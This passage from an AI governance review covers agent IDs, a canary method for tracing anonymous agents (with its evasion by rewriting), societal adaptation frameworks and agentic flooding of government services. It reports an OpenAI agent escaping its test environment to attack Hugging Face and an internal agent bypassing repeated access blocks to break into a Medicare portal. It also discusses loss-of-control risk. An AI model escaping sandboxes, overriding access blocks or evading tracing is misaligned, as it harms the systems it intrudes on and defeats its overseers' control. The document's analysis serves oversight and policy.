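The infrastructure paper also warns against settling on a bad standard too early. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, lets any network claim a route to any other without proof. In 2008 an internet provider in Pakistan tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally sent out routing information that took the site down worldwide. A verifiable version of the protocol exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it because they get most of the benefits only after many others have switched. If agents and websites came to depend on IDs that anyone can forge, replacing those IDs could be just as slow.

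So far, few standards for agents exist that could become locked in. ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests with HTTP Message Signatures, a general web standard published in 2024. The signature lets a website confirm that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but it doesn't identify the specific instance. Google has recruited large companies to support its A2A protocol, a standard for communication between agents.

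A break-in in 2026 showed the problem with having no common standard. During an evaluation, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed something wrong in its evaluation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody knew where the attack came from until the two investigations connected. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic and ask it to intervene.

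### Tracing agents that carry no ID

Chocron and colleagues, who are not from GovAI, propose a method that needs no registration of agents in advance. It relies on the fact that many agents use a model hosted by another company, which keeps logs for each account. The victim sees what the agent does, and the model's host sees the account, but neither can connect the two. The method connects them with a "canary", a distinctive signal that an investigator plants where the agent will read it:

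1. The investigator places the canary in a conversation, web page or file and notes when the agent reads it.
2. The investigator sends the canary and a narrow time window to the companies that host models.
3. Each company searches its own logs for that window and produces a ranked list of matching sessions.
4. The company warns or suspends the account, or passes the result to the investigator.

An investigator can trace a careless user's agent by planting a made-up reference number in a conversation with it. In the tests, the researchers recovered every such code. A criminal could defeat this method by having software rewrite all incoming text before the model sees it. Against such a criminal, the investigator plants a combination of ordinary features that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood, topic and style of speech.

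In the conversation tests there were 30 possible features. With five planted, a scammer who knew the whole list would still face 142,506 possible combinations. The host reported a match when it found at least three of the five in a conversation, or four of the five on a web page or in a hacking session. The table shows the share of marked sessions it found:

| Setting | No evasion | General rephrasing | Rewriting of every listed feature | False matches |
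|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking tasks | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The weak result for conversations matters most for phone scams. Planting nine features instead of five helps a lot, and the host still found 84.7% of marked conversations after targeted rewriting. The rewriting also doubled the length of the messages and removed over a quarter of the names and numbers in them, which would hamper a scammer.

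Even a low rate of false matches can flag many innocent conversations. If 10,000 innocent conversations were active in the time window, a rate of 1.5% would produce 150 false matches. A stricter setting reduced the rate to 0.2%, or 20 false matches, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. Investigators could use the matches as a shortlist, but a company that suspended every account on it would punish many innocent users.

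The tests may also overstate how well the method works. The conversations were synthetic, and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The method cannot trace agents whose models run entirely on the user's own hardware. But unlike IDs, it can work when a scammer uses a hosted model and refuses to identify the agent.

### The Medicare breach

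Another incident involving OpenAI, in June 2026, is a useful test of these tools. According to documents tabled in Australia's parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data.

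OpenAI told the agency that the agent had, without a password, used the public reporting interface to make the server carry out instructions. It had read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, also said the data were aggregated statistics.

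The delays were long:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to its first reading | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

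OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. It wanted to finish investigating before it told the agency, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It reported the breach by email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.

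Any judgement about which tools would have helped is an inference. An oversight layer at OpenAI had the best chance of preventing the breach. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks. A monitor that paused the agent after the first few blocks could have stopped it before it reached the Medicare portal. A permission manifest would probably have made no difference to an agent that was already ignoring barriers, and an agent channel would not have closed the flaw in the public interface.

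An agent ID would have helped Services Australia less than in the Hugging Face case, where the victim had noticed an attack but did not know whose agent was responsible. The tabled documents show that Services Australia investigated only after OpenAI emailed it, so it already knew whose agent was involved. If the agency had spotted the intrusion in June, an ID attached to the agent's requests could have led it to OpenAI within hours. A canary search might also have worked, perhaps using a distinctive file name that the agent had read on the server. Both methods require the victim to notice the intrusion first. To roll back the agent's actions, the agency could delete the test file, but it could not undo the agent's access to the data.

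Incident reporting would have shortened the later delays. If OpenAI had been required to report the incident within a week of recording it internally, Services Australia would have heard by 19 August, about three weeks earlier than it did. A dedicated contact point for urgent reports might also have shortened the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office.

The Australian government is focusing on reporting. In November it accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). The review did not itself create a duty to report (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). But the government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to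 notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened the eight weeks or so before OpenAI recorded this one. It could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Another recommendation might counter that by creating a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. If courts counted monitoring of internal test runs among those steps, developers would have a reason to watch their agents before release as well as after.

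## How can society limit harm from AI capabilities that have already spread?

Australia's planned reporting rules are meant to help other people learn of a problem sooner and act on it. Bernardi and colleagues would call this adaptation, since the rules would not change what AI systems can do.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" compares adapting to AI with adapting to climate change. Cutting emissions tackles climate change at its source, while adaptation limits the damage from warming that happens anyway. The paper cites an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance.

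### From capability to harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI capability to its harmful effects into five steps:

1. Development: someone builds the capability.
2. Diffusion: it becomes available to users.
3. Use: someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, deliberately or by accident.
4. Initial harm: the first harmful event happens.
5. Impact: further damage follows, such as deaths or economic losses.

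Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, through avoidance, defence and remedy respectively. In the paper's main example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model for spear phishing, writing deceptive messages tailored to individual staff at an arms manufacturer.

| Step | What happens | Type of measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The criminal sends the messages | Avoidance | Make staff contact details harder to find; threaten credible punishment |
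| Initial harm | The criminal gets into sensitive files | Defence | Train staff to spot phishing; let very few people open the files, and only with colleagues' approval |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy | Plant false documents among the real ones; discourage staff with relevant know-how from working for the buyer |

A measure's category depends on which step it interrupts, not on when the measure is taken. Courts punish criminals after the crime, but punishment counts as avoidance because the threat of it deters people. The false documents count as a remedy even though the company must plant them before the theft.

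In an AI Resilience blog post, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, the adaptation paper's first author, Jamie Bernardi, changes the example to a criminal who wants money, where the remedy is insurance or compensation. These work much better than any remedy for stolen weapons secrets, so the arms manufacturer has more reason to spend on avoidance and defence.

The 2024 paper applies the framework to three larger threats:

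- Election manipulation: fake media mislead voters. Governments can criminalise interference, platforms can detect and label the fakes, and in extreme cases officials can rerun the election.
- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure: AI helps terrorists disable a power grid, for example. States can cooperate to prosecute them, defenders can use AI to find and patch flaws, and hospitals can keep backup power.
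- Loss of control: institutions hand over important decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until humans can no longer oversee them. Governments can limit automation, require human approval, and remove harmful AI decision-makers from their roles.

The framework fits loss of control least well. One suggested defence is to invest in making AI systems act as people wish, which looks more like a development measure because it changes the systems themselves. The remedy also depends on humans still being able to remove the AI. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, makes a similar case for adapting to misuse but explicitly leaves out AI takeover (Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*). Her reason is that societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people.

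### The adaptation cycle

No list of measures stays adequate for long if AI keeps changing. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to repeat three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Find possible responses and evaluate them.
3. Implement the suitable ones and measure whether they work.

They define resilience as society's capacity to run this cycle. A flood barrier, for example, is an adaptation, while resilience includes having people who can forecast the flood, compare designs and get the barrier built.

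Visibility helps with the first step. Governments can learn something about a system from reports of large training runs before it exists, and more from tests before its release. After release, they need to know where people are using the system and what has gone wrong. Bernardi and colleagues list agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs among the sources of information about use. For instance, if these showed that agents were filling in more and more benefit claims, a ministry could prepare before a backlog formed, and later use the same records to check whether its preparations had worked.

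Chan and colleagues count agent infrastructure as a subset of adaptation because it changes an agent's surroundings rather than its capabilities. Infrastructure does not include laws, regulatory action, civic initiatives or the use of AI for a specific purpose, such as finding security flaws, but it can help with these. For example, a law against scams is easier to enforce if identity binding connects the scammer's agent to a person.

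The infrastructure Chan and colleagues describe can serve avoidance, defence and remedy, although they do not sort it into these categories. The prospect of being traced may deter a fraudster, an oversight layer may stop a fraudulent payment, and a rollback may return the money.

### Nine recommendations and the time to carry them out

The adaptation paper ends with nine recommendations in three groups:

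- Understanding: measure and predict AI risks, give outside experts a role in scrutinising AI companies, and set up incident reporting.
- Implementation: release frontier systems in stages, improve public understanding of AI, and punish known harmful uses.
- Strategy: use AI for defence, cooperate internationally, and fund adaptation.

Staged release, which means giving a system to a few users first and gradually widening access, does not fit well on this list. The paper's own framework classes it as a control on diffusion, so it cannot also be adaptation, which by definition holds diffusion fixed. Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because it gives society time to adapt. That is a good reason, but it means that adaptation relies partly on the controls whose failures it is supposed to compensate for.

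Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Governments and companies can lengthen it by delaying wide release or by forecasting the capability earlier. Open models currently lag by about three to seven months, which may be long enough to patch important software but probably not to develop a new antiviral drug or overhaul security at every hospital, so earlier forecasts are important. Toner concedes that the buffer could still be too short, for example if a new technique suddenly made widely available models much better at hacking.

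The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, arguing that if restrictions gain only a few months, resilience is the urgent priority. They point out that automated tools have long outperformed humans at finding software flaws, and that although attackers could freely use these tools, defenders used them to make software safer. But they admit that earlier transitions were painful. When such attacks were new, 15-year-olds could take down leading websites, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

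### Choosing measures and acting in time

The framework helps people think of measures but not choose between them. Bernardi and colleagues say they make no claims about how likely or important their three threats are, or about the merits of the measures they list. A government could use the framework to list both phishing training and backup generators as options, but would need other evidence to decide how much to spend on each. The second step of the cycle calls for such evidence, including on cost-effectiveness, but Bernardi and colleagues leave that work to others.

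Some harms also have no adequate remedy. Compensation spreads the cost of a cyberattack, but it does not bring back a patient who died when the attack cut off the power. If people permanently lost control of AI, nobody would be able to provide a remedy. For threats like these, nearly all protection has to come from earlier steps.

Adaptation can also be too slow. In a blog post, Bernardi presents road safety as a success for adaptation because deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles grew, but cars had been spreading for decades by then. Even after people widely understood the dangers of smoking, measures against it took decades. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond and that some of the damage may be irreversible.

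Governments have been slow to invest in resilience. In the United States, Kapoor and Narayanan explain, it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, all of which are difficult for the federal government. Restrictions on AI companies can look easier because the president's administration can impose some of them alone. This difficulty is a reason to improve government, as they recommend, but until that happens it also makes relying on adaptation riskier. Bernardi and colleagues themselves warn that adaptation should not leave developers free to release risky systems.

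### Measuring resilience

A government that wants to become more resilient needs some idea of where it stands. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring three things for each risk:

- vulnerability: background conditions that make a society more susceptible, such as heavy reliance on digital services
- coping capacity: resources for responding to a shock and recovering from it, such as cybersecurity staff or stockpiles of medicine
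- adaptive capacity: longer-term measures, such as security standards or the screening of orders for synthetic DNA

The researchers tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyber, chemical and biological risks. They left out loss of control because the definitions needed to assess it were still underdeveloped. They found weaknesses, including poor adherence to good cybersecurity practice across government, but could not say whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no ideal level or scores from other countries to compare it with. The Medicare breach the following year fits their concern about government cybersecurity, though one incident is not enough to validate a set of indicators.

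Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, apply the framework to companies that deploy agents. They created 16 indicators and looked for evidence of them in 21 public Microsoft documents. Coverage was strongest where resilience also suited the company's product strategy, as with identity controls for agents and security software. It was weaker on firm limits, emergency shutdown and help for people harmed by agents. Because the study relied on public documents, it may have missed measures that Microsoft does not disclose.

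Simons and colleagues also raise the objection that talk of "resilience" can pass responsibility to people who must then adjust to a technology they did not choose. Their own case gives this objection some support, since Microsoft's guidance shifts responsibility for safe deployment towards its customers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, finds that efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested. It defines resilience more broadly than Bernardi and colleagues do, to include resisting a shock, keeping essential services going, recovering, and becoming less vulnerable to the next shock. The measures it gives as examples, such as backups, quarantines and stockpiles, have a track record against dangers that did not involve AI, but there is little evidence on how well they would work against AI-enabled attacks.

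Funding is also small. The UK's AISI offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes it will support. Because the benefits of resilience are widely spread, each organisation has an incentive to let others pay for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists defensive AI, public understanding of AI and better recovery from disruption as goals.

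### Agentic flooding of government services

AI agents can strain government services by causing surges in the number or complexity of requests, and some governments are already adapting. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) studies these surges and defines agents broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

In each of 12 countries, the researchers looked at the same 13 areas of government, including benefits, tax, courts and freedom-of-information requests. They used a language model to list 2,288 services that might be affected, then used other model runs to research and review them. A human checked the results. They kept the 84 cases that had a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence of a change in demand, and a public statement by an official or reputable outside source that AI was involved.

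In 87% of the cases, the main cause was easily generated text, which people usually submitted themselves. Some letters to German social courts ran to over 4,000 pages. Agents that could navigate government websites on their own were not yet evident. Unlike phishing, flooding seemed to come mostly from people acting in good faith. Each request may be legitimate and even beneficial, but their combined volume causes harm.

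The study cannot show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues included only cases that somebody had already attributed to AI. Dividing 84 by 2,288 does not give a rate either, because the model searched for services likely to be affected, and a rejected service may have been flooded without anyone publicly blaming AI. The 87% may be too high, because officials can recognise AI-written prose more easily than a short form that an agent has filled in. Only 25 cases have yearly figures for demand, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released.

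Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would need officials and experts in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. That carries some weight, but officials everywhere read similar news about AI, so their mistakes might not be independent. The study is better evidence of how governments respond when they believe AI is flooding a service:

| Response | Cases (of 84) | Example | Closest type of adaptation |
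|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 14 | Japan blocked submissions to a consultation by IP address | Avoidance |
| Small redesigns | 13 | South Korea introduced a way to check that case numbers in court filings are genuine | Defence |
| AI tools | 21 | Brazil improved its detection of fake medical certificates | Defence |

Schmitz and colleagues do not use the categories in the last column, and other readings are possible. A remedy might be to compensate people whose claims were stuck in a backlog.

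Friction, such as fees and access limits, can be introduced quickly because it usually needs little new technology or law. Australia, for example, has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. But friction can shut out people who are entitled to help. Suppose the tax office owes a woman £60, but she values the effort of claiming it at £70, so she does not claim. If a chatbot reduces the effort to £40, she claims. Adding a £25 fee brings the total to £65 and stops her again, even though her claim is valid. Fees are hardest on poorer people, and charging them for welfare applications is illegal in many places. Limits on the number of requests do not stop someone from sending a single 4,000-page letter.

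Redesigning a service could avoid much of this trade-off. A structured form limits the length of a request, and a digital identity system can fill in details the government already knows. But large redesigns can take years or decades, and all 13 redesigns in the study were small. AI tools can process more requests without turning anyone away, although laws often restrict automated decisions.

Schmitz and colleagues expect friction will usually be enough to keep services running, but worry that governments will choose it because nothing else is ready in time. They recommend that governments check now which services are exposed, clarify which responses are legal, and connect digital identity to the services most at risk. Those are probably services that offer money but have relied on difficult paperwork to keep demand down, such as courts and tax offices. Identity checks would need careful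 design, because they too can shut out people who lack documents or digital skills.
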